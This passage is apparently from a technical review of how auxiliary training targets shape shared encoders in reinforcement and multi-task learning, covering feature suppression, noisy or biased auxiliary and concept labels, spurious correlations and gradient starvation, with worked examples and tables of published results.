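The corridor ahead of a robot is either clear or blocked by a forklift, and the robot receives a reward of +1 when it is clear and −1 when it is blocked. At each step, the corridor stays in the same state with probability 0.65, so the transition matrix of this main process has eigenvalues 1 and 0.3. An overhead lamp, which is independent of the forklift, is either on or off and stays in the same state with probability 0.95, so its transition matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9.

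For two independent processes, the eigenvalues of the combined process are the products of the separate ones.

| Pattern over the four states | Eigenvalue | Reduction in reconstruction loss if kept | Kept by a two-feature encoder | Needed for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every state | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Lamp on or off | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.81 | yes | no |
| Corridor clear or blocked | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.09 | no | yes |
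| Both together | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.07 | no | no |

An encoder trained on reconstruction alone keeps the constant and the lamp and drops the corridor, because encoding the lamp reduces the loss nine times as much as encoding the corridor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are +1.37 when the corridor is clear and −1.37 when it is blocked, but the best value prediction from the two remaining features is zero in every state. An encoder trained on self-prediction alone would also drop the corridor, because the transition matrix is symmetric.

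A third feature would solve the problem here, but a more complicated distraction could take up that one too. Voelcker and colleagues proved that if an irrelevant process has enough eigenvalues larger than the main process's second-largest, the top $k$ features retain nothing about the reward except its average. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) describes a similar failure in encoders that learn physical systems from recordings. An encoder that favours whatever is easiest to predict identifies each recording by its slow noise and loses the dynamics of the system.

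### Adding each loss to value learning

In the lamp example, the value loss did not affect the encoder. Designers normally train on the value and auxiliary losses together, and two further propositions by Voelcker and colleagues cover this case. Both propositions assume that the reward is a combination of at most $k$ eigenvectors, so that an encoder with $k$ features could represent the value function perfectly.

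Voelcker and colleagues show in Proposition 5 that when self-prediction is added to TD learning, there is still an encoder at which both losses are stationary and the value error is zero. The proposition does not show that training will reach this solution or stay there, and they leave its stability as an open question.

Proposition 6 concerns TD learning combined with reconstruction. If the eigenvectors that make up the reward do not all lie in the span of the top $k$ singular vectors, no stationary point of the combined loss has zero value error. Adding reconstruction therefore rules out the perfect solution even though the encoder has enough capacity to represent it.

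The proof of this second result wrongly treats the top $k$ singular vectors as the only stationary solution for reconstruction. Any other set of $k$ singular vectors is also stationary, although unstable under reconstruction alone. In the lamp example, an encoder that keeps the constant and the corridor is stationary for both losses and has no value error. The proof still holds when no set of $k$ singular vectors contains the reward's eigenvectors, which is possible only if $P$ is not symmetric.

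Suppose, for simplicity, that the value head in the example fits the true values directly. During joint training, the encoder then keeps the corridor feature if the auxiliary weight is below about 10 and replaces it with the lamp feature if the weight is higher. If the rewards are a tenth as large, this threshold falls a hundredfold, to about 0.1, because the value loss scales with the square of the rewards. The same auxiliary weight could therefore be harmless in an environment with large rewards but badly harm value learning in one with small rewards.

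Proposition 6 also does not quantify the harm. When the reward overlaps only partly with the favoured features, a small auxiliary weight may cause an error too small to measure, as it did in the one-feature encoder of the previous section.

Voelcker and colleagues concluded that self-prediction is usually a better auxiliary loss than reconstruction, and it performed better in three of the five MinAtar games they tested. Later work found exceptions. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* found its self-prediction loss crucial in some environments and detrimental in others. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combined self-prediction with observation prediction and reported several tasks on which the combination outperformed either loss alone. The paper chose those tasks for closer analysis because the combination had done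 well on them, so they do not show how often combining the losses helps.

### Actions, changing policies and nonlinear networks

The model of Voelcker and colleagues averages over the agent's actions, whereas practical systems usually predict the next features from the current features and the chosen action. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* that conditioning on the action changes which eigenvectors the encoder keeps. Self-prediction without actions ranks each eigenvector by the square of its average eigenvalue across actions, while the action-conditional version uses the average of the squared eigenvalues, which also gives more weight to eigenvectors whose eigenvalues differ between actions.

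A gate might stay as it is with probability 0.9 when a robot waits, and change with probability 0.9 when the robot presses a button. The eigenvalue is then 0.8 for waiting and −0.8 for pressing. If the robot chooses between the two at random, the average is zero, so self-prediction without actions gives no incentive to represent the gate. Self-prediction with actions gives the gate a score of 0.64. The policy could need to know the gate's state, so an analysis that leaves out actions may predict feature suppression where a practical system would have none.

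Khetarpal and colleagues still assume that the agent collects data by choosing actions uniformly at random and that all actions share the same eigenvectors. They describe some of their assumptions as strong and impractical. *TD-JEPA* (2025) goes further in one respect, because its self-predictive loss can recover information about the long-run behaviour of several policies at once. Neither analysis covers an improving policy, which changes the transition matrix and can thereby change the ranking of features.

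Some of the conclusions depend on linearity. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) compared an auxiliary self-prediction loss with a loss that trains a model to preserve values. The same model minimizes both losses only if the value function is a linear function of the features plus a constant. Such features can be hard to learn in complex environments.

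In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed TD learning in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, using environments constructed so that the value depends on unknown quadratic features of a $d$-dimensional observation. A single update on an informative target moved the hidden features towards the quadratic pattern in that target. Updating the hidden layer and the head together produced a response to the pattern $2(d+1)$ times as large as updating the head alone. The network could then use an inaccurate value estimate for a later stage to learn useful features for an earlier stage that had no reward of its own.

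Li and colleagues did not include an auxiliary head, but their result is relevant to the case for using one. They found that value learning can build its own features from imperfect targets if those targets contain a strong enough signal. However, their imperfect estimates are incomplete versions of the right answer, unlike a biased hazard label.

### From an irrelevant target to a faulty hazard label

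The reconstruction target in the lamp example was accurate but mostly irrelevant. To apply the argument to a mislabelled hazard, we need to know what the encoder learns from an arbitrary target. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a network with linear heads learns the auxiliary targets by ordinary supervised training, the best features are the top left-singular vectors of the target matrix, which has one row per state and one column per target.

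The result holds even if the targets are wrong. With unlimited data, the column for a hazard label contains the average recorded label in each state, so the encoder also learns any systematic error in the labels.

The corridor and the lamp illustrate this. Suppose the encoder has only one feature, each head can add its own constant, and the value head again fits the true values directly. The auxiliary head learns a hazard label with a squared loss and an auxiliary weight of 1. The table gives the share of the variation in value that the best shared feature does not explain.

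| Recorded hazard label | Angle between label and value | Value error, rewards ±1 | Value error, rewards ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0° | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed at random one time in five | 0° | 0% | 0% |
| Misses the forklift when the lamp is off | 55° | 0.2% | 62% |
| Records the lamp instead of the forklift | 90° | 0% | 100% |

Noisy, biased and misaligned labels have the same effects as in the previous section, but the biased and misaligned ones do far more damage when rewards are small, because small rewards weaken the value loss that competes with the auxiliary loss.

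Applying these theorems to a real robot requires several assumptions, the least secure of which is that the encoder has limited capacity. Predicting a single hazard label needs only one feature, while reconstruction can use as many as there are states. Since modern encoders usually have far more features than tasks, the theorems give less reason to worry about one faulty hazard head than about reconstructing a cluttered scene. The risk is greater if the designer adds many heads that share the same labelling fault, or if reward is so rare that the value loss barely influences the encoder.

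The argument also assumes that the average label in each state stays fixed. If a label is computed from the robot's later behavior, that average changes as the policy improves. For example, if the robot learns to stop for forklifts, the label "hazard within the next few steps" becomes rarer in front of them, even though the forklifts are just as dangerous. None of these theorems covers a target that changes this way.

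## Experiments that corrupt auxiliary labels on purpose

In the linear models of the last two sections, random errors in an auxiliary label mostly average out, but systematic errors pull the shared encoder towards the wrong features. Experimenters can test the claim about random errors by replacing a known share of the labels in a well-labelled dataset. The results depend on how the network uses the auxiliary prediction. In one experiment, a network with a separate auxiliary head lost only the benefit of the auxiliary target. In another, the network had to base its main prediction on the corrupted attributes, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 4%.

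### A helper task with random labels

Khanal and Kanan (2021), in *How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?*, ran an early direct test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They split the classes at random into two tasks of 50 classes each and kept the main task's labels clean. The tasks shared an encoder, a double-width version of the standard image network ResNet18, but each had its own head. Training alternated between images from the two tasks and weighted their losses equally.

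In Khanal and Kanan's experiment, the main task reached 75.63% accuracy when trained alone and 79.50% when trained with a cleanly labeled auxiliary task. They replaced the auxiliary labels with other classes from the same task, at 12 probabilities between 0 and 1, and the gain shrank as corruption rose. When every auxiliary label was wrong, main-task accuracy averaged over three ways of splitting the classes was about the same as the single-task baseline, so the corruption removed the benefit without causing negative transfer.

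The teacher-student theory, however, predicts harm from an equally weighted target once its noise is large enough. Khanal and Kanan may have seen no harm because they tested the version of the network with the lowest validation loss on the main task, so a decline later in training would not have counted. They also found that when the network did memorise the wrong labels, accuracy on the main task fell below the baseline at high levels of corruption, though they report that a well-tuned regularizer can prevent this. The same corrupted labels could therefore harm the main task or leave it unharmed, depending on how the experimenter trained the network and when training stopped.

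The helper task had its own photographs, whereas an ordinary auxiliary head is trained on the same images as the main task. In another experiment, closer to the usual arrangement, they trained a network to recognise 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes and corrupted the labels for one group of objects, leaving the other group's labels on the same images clean. As corruption rose to its maximum, average precision on the corrupted group fell from 31.3% to 6.4%, while precision on the clean group stayed level. But they did not train a network on the clean group alone, so it is unclear whether the other group's labels had helped it even before they were corrupted.

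### Corrupted concepts

A concept bottleneck is a network that first predicts human-named attributes, called concepts, and then makes its main prediction from those concepts alone. To identify a bird, it might first predict the colour of the wings and the shape of the bill. The design is appealing because people can read and correct these intermediate predictions.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how random errors in the concept labels affect these models. They used CUB (about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts) and AwA2 (about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts). They flipped each concept label independently with a fixed probability. They also replaced class labels at the same rate, but corrupting the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as corrupting both.

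| Labels flipped | CUB: concept accuracy | CUB: species accuracy | AwA2: concept accuracy | AwA2: animal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

At 40% corruption, the network still got 85.4% of the bird concepts right but could hardly identify a species. Accuracy on AwA2 held up better until 30%, perhaps because the dataset has only a quarter as many classes, and then fell 35 points in one step. Changing the image network did not help. With a vision transformer, accuracy on CUB fell from 73.7% to 31.1% when 20% of labels were wrong and to 1.7% at 40%.

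Park and colleagues compared these results with a bottleneck trained on clean concept labels, not with a network trained without concepts, so the losses in the table do not measure transfer gain in the sense used so far. Training on the concepts still did harm at 40% corruption, since any reasonable network trained on species alone would do better than 4%, but we cannot tell from the table whether it helped or hurt at 10%.

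### Whether the encoder and the predictor learned together

The main and auxiliary tasks normally train the shared encoder together. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues instead trained the two parts of the bottleneck separately. The concept predictor learned concepts from images, and a linear classifier learned species from the recorded concept labels. They combined the two parts only at test time, so the main loss could not correct the encoder's features.

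They also tried two other methods. In sequential training, the classifier learns from the concept predictor's outputs once that predictor has finished training. In joint training, both losses update the encoder at the same time, as they would with an auxiliary head. With 40% of labels corrupted, the three methods gave very different results:

| Training method | CUB: concept accuracy | CUB: species accuracy | AwA2: concept accuracy | AwA2: animal accuracy |
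|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |
| Sequential | 85.4% | 6.1% | 75.3% | 70.1% |
| Joint | 57.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 81.7% |

Joint training recovered much of the main-task accuracy but reduced concept accuracy to only slightly above chance. The main loss probably turned the concept outputs into general-purpose features that no longer matched their names. On AwA2, the joint network's accuracy fell only 7 points from its clean level of 88.8%. The larger drop on CUB may come partly from corrupted class labels, which affect the encoder in joint training.

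The fall to 4.0% therefore shows the effect of making a classifier rely on bad intermediate answers, so it does not estimate how much a noisy auxiliary head would damage shared features. The joint results are a closer guide, although the main prediction still has to pass through the concepts.

### Why a side head does less damage

A main head that takes shared features $h$ as input can compute its output as a weighted sum, $v \cdot h$. If some features help only with a corrupted auxiliary label, training can set their weights in $v$ close to zero, so they have little effect on the output. The auxiliary head can still hurt the main task by distorting or crowding out useful features, but the main head never receives its wrong predictions as input.

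In a bottleneck, the weighted sum is over the predicted concepts themselves. The classifier can still set a concept's weight to zero, but then the information in that concept has no other route to the output. A more flexible classifier does not solve this. When Park and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a two-layer network, species accuracy at 20% corruption fell from 50.3% to 47.4%.

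Small concept errors also add up. With 112 concepts, 96.5% accuracy means about 4 wrong concepts per photograph, and 85.4% means about 16. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the same effect in *Measuring What Matters* with networks that check Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are valid. Lowering the image resolution made each of the 27 detectors only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one detector error rose from a quarter to more than half.

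The damage also depends on which concepts are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) added errors to predicted concepts at test time and compared a linear classifier with one that matched the full list of concepts against a typical list for each class. The linear classifier lost more accuracy, possibly because its weighted sum magnifies errors in heavily weighted concepts.

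In the bird experiments, the errors fell on heavily weighted concepts. Park and colleagues called a concept susceptible if noise lowered its accuracy by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts met this definition. With 40% of labels flipped, the network's average accuracy was 85.4% across all concepts, but it was 98.6% on the other concepts and only 39.6% on the susceptible ones, which is worse than chance. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the classification were all susceptible.

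### Flipping a rare label

Flipping harmed some concepts much more than others, even though every concept had the same chance of being flipped. One likely reason is that flips distort rare labels more than common ones.

Suppose the delivery robot records 10,000 frames, of which 1% show a real hazard, and a fault flips 10% of the labels at random.

| | Recorded as hazard | Recorded as safe |
|---|---|---|
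| 100 hazardous frames | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 safe frames | 990 | 8,910 |

The log now has 1,080 frames marked as hazardous (10.8% of the total), but only 90 of them (8.3%) show a hazard. Corrupting 10% of the labels in the CIFAR-100 experiment would distort the meaning of each label far less. Because the classes are equally common and the replacements are random, about 90% of the images labelled "apple" would still show apples.

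The teacher-student formula assumes zero-mean noise, which raises a label as often as it lowers it. Label flips are different because they can only raise a 0 or lower a 1. The average error is +0.1 on safe frames and −0.1 on hazardous frames. Since nearly all frames are safe, the flips raise the average label from 0.01 to 0.108.

With unlimited data, an auxiliary head could still separate hazardous frames from the rest, because hazardous frames would still be labelled hazardous more often. With limited data, the signal is much weaker than the flip rate suggests. After 10% of labels are flipped, the true state explains only 6.6% of the variance in the recorded labels when 1% of frames are hazardous, compared with 64% if half were. Most of the variation in the auxiliary head's targets is then random, and a network that memorises its training examples will shape its features to fit about a thousand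 mistakes along with 90 correctly labelled hazards.

Designers often give rare positive examples more weight in the loss, which can make this worse. If the robot's designer weights each recorded hazard by 99, to balance the true frequencies of safe and hazardous frames, the 990 false alarms receive the extra weight too. The robot then minimises the loss by predicting a 92% chance of hazard on a plainly safe frame.

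Park and colleagues observed that many bird concepts were rare in the clean data and a few were common. After they flipped 40% of the labels, most concepts occurred about 2,000 times each. With that much flipping, a concept present on 5% of birds would be recorded on 41% of them, and one present on 30% would be recorded on 46%, so a sixfold difference in frequency almost disappears. Park and colleagues suggest that this change makes rare but informative concepts harder to learn.

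It may also explain why a network can do worse than chance on some concepts and almost perfectly on others. At 40% corruption, a bird that has a rare concept is labeled as having it 60% of the time, while the average over all birds is only slightly above 40%. A network that has only partly learned the concept will predict a probability between the two for such a bird. This is often below 50%, so the concept is marked absent, which is correct for most birds but wrong for the species that have the concept. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that similar concepts were susceptible across different random seeds, which suggests a cause in the data.

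### How much a repair can recover

People can correct a bottleneck's concepts by hand, but this may not fully undo the damage from noisy training. Park and colleagues tested the most extreme case by replacing every predicted concept with its true value. The network trained on clean labels then reached 99.8% accuracy on CUB. Networks trained with 10%, 20% and 30% corruption reached 98.4%, 95.7% and 89.4%, but the one trained with 40% reached only 53.1%, which is lower than the clean network's accuracy without any corrections. Since the classifier was now receiving correct concepts, the remaining errors must have come from the classifier itself, which had also learned from corrupted concepts. For one species of sparrow, it gave very little weight to informative concepts such as a grey back and too much to irrelevant ones.

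Correcting a few concepts helped much more at moderate noise than at higher noise. With 20% of labels corrupted, correcting the ten concepts the network was least certain about raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%. With 40% corrupted, the same number of corrections raised it only from 4.0% to 10.7%.

Park and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if they shift slightly. On CUB, it raised accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% corruption and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. On AwA2 at 40%, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 46.5%. But the method also improved the CUB network trained on clean labels, from 74.3% to 79.0%. Corrupting 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 25 points with the method and 24 without it, so on this dataset it improved accuracy without making the network less sensitive to noise.

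### Later tests of networks with another route to the answer

Two of the later studies described here compare strict bottlenecks with networks that can use other information, though none repeats the two-task experiment of Khanal and Kanan. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) added random noise to the concept values used to train two networks that classify materials, one with a bottleneck and one with concept whitening. Concept whitening aligns parts of a hidden layer with named concepts but does not force the prediction to depend on them alone. The whitened network's accuracy stayed fairly steady as the noise increased, while the bottleneck's depended more strongly on the noise. At the highest noise levels, both networks learned the concepts much less well.

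Skirzyński and colleagues made a similar comparison with pictures of fictional robots, which a network had to sort into two types by their body parts. They first used accurate labels for 12 concepts, then labels for the same concepts from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The standard bottleneck's accuracy fell from 77.6% with the accurate labels to 71.9% with CLIP's, though part of this drop may be because the researchers used a different version of the bottleneck for the CLIP labels. A concept embedding model, in which each concept's output is a list of numbers that can carry extra information about the image, scored 85.8% with the accurate labels and 84.8% with CLIP's.

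Their study also includes the single-task baseline that the bird experiments lack. An ordinary network trained only on the robot types scored 88%, higher than any concept-based network scored before corrections. The concepts did not improve accuracy, although they made the predictions easier to inspect.

Skirzyński and colleagues found that an extra route to the answer does not always protect the main task. Their test included ECBM, an energy-based design that uses a single encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the robot's type, much as a main head and an auxiliary head share an encoder. ECBM scored 74.0% with the accurate concept labels, and gained 8 points when they removed the concept terms from its loss. They attribute the harm to an incomplete list of concepts, which left out some foot shapes that appeared only in the test images. With CLIP's labels for the same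 list, ECBM scored 83.8%, so the more accurate labels did more harm to the shared encoding. This is a direct case of auxiliary training making shared features worse, although it involves one design on one artificial task, and ECBM's score with the accurate labels varied considerably between runs.

### Labels made by other models

Flipping labels at random is convenient for experiments, but designers are more likely to get faulty labels from another model. That model's errors usually follow a pattern, because a model tends to make similar mistakes on similar images.

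Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better*, tested machine-made labels on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. Their network learned to divide an image into types of object and to estimate depth and the direction each surface faces. They then used pretrained models to label two added auxiliary tasks, finding 80 kinds of everyday object and classifying the whole image into one of 1,000 categories. All tasks had equal weight.

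| Training on NYUv2 | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth error in metres | Surface direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | 43.58 | 0.588 | 19.49 |
| Three tasks together | 43.47 | 0.593 | 21.91 |
| With two machine-labelled tasks added | 40.47 | 0.611 | 22.13 |

Training the three original tasks together already caused negative transfer, with an average drop in performance of 4.45% relative to training each alone. Adding the machine-labelled tasks increased the average drop to 8.17%, and segmentation suffered most. Three methods that adjust task weights during training to balance all the tasks did even worse, with average drops between 8.59% and 15.23%. Three others, which adjust the weights to benefit one main task, avoided most of the additional drop by quickly reducing the added tasks' weights to zero.

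These results look worse than those of the CIFAR-100 experiment, where even completely random labels left performance on the main task near its baseline. Patterned errors could explain the difference, because a network can learn a labelling model's consistent mistakes from the images but can only memorise random ones.

However, the NYUv2 experiment cannot establish this, because besides introducing label errors, the two added tasks increased the number of tasks competing for the encoder from three to five, and their categories came from models trained on other kinds of image. Even perfect labels for 1,000 general categories might be of little use for indoor scenes, in which case the target would be misaligned as well as biased. On PASCAL-Context, a more varied set of photographs, the added tasks increased the average loss only from 3.26% to 4.12%. Li and colleagues say the machine-labelled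 tasks generalised well there, which suggests the match between task and images matters.

Correct labels can also hurt the main task if another part of the auxiliary branch fails. In another test on NYUv2, Li and colleagues froze the depth head. Under a method that weights tasks by estimated uncertainty, the segmentation score fell from 43.97 to 32.77, a far larger drop than the machine-made labels had caused. A method that learned the weights by checking their effect on the main task kept the score at about 44.

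Patterned errors can do less harm than random ones. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe each bird species using the CUB concepts and trained a bottleneck on its answers. By their measure, the answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time, yet species accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 68.5%, a much smaller loss than from flipping 10% of the labels at random. This is probably because ChatGPT labelled whole species, so every photograph of a species had the same description. Even a wrong description could still distinguish that species from others. Consistent errors do harm when they erase a distinction that the robot needs, as when a hazard detector misses every forklift in poor light.

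An experimenter could measure how much of the drop in performance on NYUv2 came from label errors by training the same network with human labels for the two added tasks, then again with random errors added to those labels at the labelling models' error rate. If performance still dropped with the human labels, the tasks themselves would be the cause. If it dropped only with the machine-made labels, the pattern of the errors would be the best explanation.

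## Experiments with auxiliary targets that are only correlated with the main task

In the robot's training building, yellow warning tape and danger usually occur together. In *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argued that such a correlation can itself cause negative transfer. A shared encoder holds the features every task needs, so the main head also has access to the auxiliary task's features. If the two tasks' labels correlate in training, the main head can lower its loss by using those features, but it then makes mistakes wherever the correlation changes.

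On artificial datasets, joint training lowered accuracy by two to three points when the correlation between the auxiliary target and the main task changed. Other researchers have used auxiliary targets to make networks rely less on spurious features, so a correlated target can either help or hurt the main task.

### The two-label example

Hu and colleagues considered a main label $Y_a$ and an auxiliary label $Y_b$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two labels agree with probability $m$. Each label has its own feature. $F_a$ follows a normal distribution with mean $Y_a\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$, and $F_b$ follows one with mean $Y_b\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. The feature $F_b$ has no causal link to the main label.

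Write $u = \mu_a F_a/\sigma_a^2$ and $v = \mu_b F_b/\sigma_b^2$ for the evidence in each feature. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction of the main label has log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1) of

$$2u + \log\frac{m\,e^{v} + (1-m)\,e^{-v}}{(1-m)\,e^{v} + m\,e^{-v}}$$

The second term is zero when $m = 0.5$, meaning the labels are uncorrelated. At any other value it depends on $F_b$, so the best main predictor uses the other task's feature. This is the first half of their Proposition 1. The second half is that even when the labels are uncorrelated, chance patterns in limited data lead a fitted classifier to put some weight on $F_b$. Hu and colleagues showed this for linear regression.

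For the delivery robot, let $Y_a$ be whether real danger lies ahead, which the value function depends on, and $Y_b$ whether tape is in view. In this invented example, tape and danger agree 90% of the time in the training building. The camera's evidence of danger averages +1 in dangerous scenes and −1 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and the camera always shows clearly whether there is tape. The second term is +2.2 with tape and −2.2 without it. In a typical dangerous scene, the evidence of danger alone gives an 88% probability of danger, which rises to 99% if there is tape and falls to 45% if there is none.

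| Building (invented) | Tape and danger agree | Accuracy from evidence of danger alone | Accuracy with tape as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training building | 90% | 84% | 93% |
| Tape unrelated to danger | 50% | 84% | 72% |
| Tape mostly in safe places | 10% | 84% | 51% |

In a building with no tape, the predictor that uses both features recognises only 46% of dangerous scenes, compared with 84% for the one that does not use tape. Whether tape helps or harms therefore depends on where the designer measures performance. In this example, using tape helps as long as tape and danger agree at least 73% of the time. More generally, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) derives a trade-off in which relying on spurious correlations may reduce the error on data like the training data.

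This calculation does not involve an auxiliary head, however. A single-task network given the same images could also lower its loss by detecting tape. Hu and colleagues reasoned that such a network can discard $F_b$ if no outside factor links it to the main label. But $F_b$ follows $Y_b$, and $Y_b$ correlates with $Y_a$, so the link exists whether or not the network has to predict $Y_b$. The auxiliary head makes the tape feature easier for the main head to use, because the encoder has to learn that feature anyway, but the size of this effect can only be measured by experiment.

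### Measuring reliance on the wrong feature

Hu and colleagues built two datasets in which they knew the cause of every label. Multi-SEM contains numerical features similar to those in the two-label example. Multi-MNIST shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the network has to identify both. No pair of digits in the training data occurs in the test data. For example, if a 3 on the left appears only with a 1, 4 or 8 on the right during training, the network can use the left digit to help identify the right one. In the test data, a 3 on the left never appears with a 1, 4 or 8 on the right, so relying on this correlation favors wrong answers.

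To measure how much a network used the wrong feature, they calculated how strongly its output for the correct class responded to a small change in each feature. For a feature $F$, let $G(F)$ be the absolute size of this gradient, added up over the dataset. The spurious score is the share that falls on features with no causal link to the label:

$$\rho_{\text{spur}} = \frac{\sum_{F\ \text{non-causal}} G(F)}{\sum_{\text{all}\ F} G(F)}$$

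A score of 0 means that the network does not respond to those features. On Multi-MNIST, a score of 0.5 would mean that it responds equally to both digits when classifying one of them.

| Dataset and training | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM, single task | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.128 |
| Multi-SEM, both tasks | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.246 |
| Multi-MNIST, single task | 0.981 | 0.874 | 0.261 |
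| Multi-MNIST, both tasks | 0.987 | 0.846 | 0.328 |

Joint training slightly raised training accuracy, so trouble fitting the data does not explain the lower held-out accuracy. The networks responded more to non-causal features and did worse when the correlation changed, as Hu and colleagues had expected. This is negative transfer at the weight they used, though on Multi-MNIST the drop in accuracy is only about 1.5 times the reported spread between runs.

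The single-task networks also had scores well above zero. More than a quarter of the response of a single-task Multi-MNIST network fell on the wrong digit, so the second task increased an existing reliance. The score is also a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy. It nearly doubled on Multi-SEM and rose by only a quarter on Multi-MNIST, yet accuracy fell by similar amounts on both.

Adding tasks widened the gap between separate and shared networks. As the number of tasks rose from two to eight, held-out accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.797 with separate networks and from 0.846 to 0.719 with a shared one, whose spurious score reached 0.594. (Hu and colleagues label these results Multi-SEM, but the two-task figures match those they report elsewhere for Multi-MNIST, so it is unclear which dataset they describe.) Adding several heads for tape, signs and floor markings may therefore be riskier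 than adding a single head.

### Separating the features of each task

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called MT-CRL (Multi-Task Causal Representation Learning). It replaces the single encoder with several modules, usually eight, and a table of weights between 0 and 1 sets how much each task uses each module. Training penalizes correlation between the outputs of different modules. A second penalty pushes the weights towards zero, so that each task uses few modules.

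The most important penalty needs two sets of data in which the labels may correlate differently. The method calculates how changing each weight in the table would change the task's loss, and penalises any difference between the two sets. A module that detects tape would lower the robot's main loss in one building and perhaps raise it in another, so the penalty would discourage the main task from using that module. Hu and colleagues used the training and validation data as the two sets. They gave the competing methods the validation data as extra training examples to keep the comparison fair.

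They tested the remedy on five benchmarks: Multi-MNIST, film ratings in 18 genres (MovieLens), and three collections of indoor or street images. They mostly split the data so that the test images came from different buildings, cities or types of scene than the training data, and the test ratings came from a later period. The table gives the change in performance relative to ordinary joint training.

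| Method | Multi-MNIST | MovieLens | Taskonomy | CityScape | NYUv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task training | +3.3% | +0.2% | −2.5% | −2.4% | −12.2% | −2.7% |
| PCGrad | +4.5% | +0.2% | +3.1% | +2.1% | +7.4% | +3.5% |
| MT-CRL without the two-set penalty | +5.9% | +0.2% | +3.2% | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.0% |
| Full MT-CRL | +8.1% | +1.1% | +7.1% | +2.8% | +8.2% | +5.5% |

The reported average gain of 5.5% is over ordinary joint training, which already beat single-task training on the three image collections. Related tasks often help each other even when the test data come from new places. Results can vary even for the same tasks. Li, Feng and colleagues found negative transfer among the three NYUv2 tasks, but here joint training did much better than separate training. The two experiments used different networks and split the images differently.

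Conflict between gradients may also have contributed to the harm on Multi-MNIST, although this was not evident from the training accuracy. PCGrad removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another task's gradient. It isn't designed to identify spurious features, yet it raised accuracy on both digits to slightly above the single-task level.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) also compares methods that separate the features and predict the main label from its own part of the encoding. In a test on handwritten digits that reversed the training correlation between digit and writing style, the two best methods outperformed the baseline by about 10%. One of them used MINE, an estimate of how much information two parts of an encoding share. Hu and colleagues had also tried a penalty based on MINE, but found it unstable and no better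 than their simpler one, so it is hard to know in advance which penalty will work.

A designer can also give more weight to the affected examples. *ORCA* (2025) describes a recommendation system that predicts whether people will click on an item and how long they will stay. The paper attributes poor predictions of moderate stays to over-reliance on the click signal, and gives extra weight to examples where the click prediction is right but the predicted time is wrong. The equivalent for the robot would be scenes where it identifies the tape correctly but misjudges the danger.

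### When an easy feature displaces a hard one

In the two-label example, the main predictor uses both features optimally. Real networks can do worse because they may favour an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. This feature suppression, which theory predicts for value learning, also occurs here.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a small network on lists of 32 binary numbers. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which requires combining several inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. If the two features' errors are independent, the best rule is to follow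 the hard feature whenever they disagree, so the network's reliance on the easy feature lowered its accuracy even on data like its training data. The network had only 256 training examples, which may have made the hard feature especially difficult to learn.

A similar pattern appeared with pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network's features held much more information about colour than about shape. In one of the two architectures, shape was harder to recover from some layers after training than before. Colour, the favoured feature, had also been easier to recover from the untrained network.

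A likely mechanism is *gradient starvation*, in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term. According to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), once a network classifies an example correctly from one feature, that example contributes little gradient for learning another. In one demonstration, shifting the training points slightly made two classes separable along one axis. A network with 500 hidden units then used only that axis, and neither longer training nor several standard regularizers changed this.

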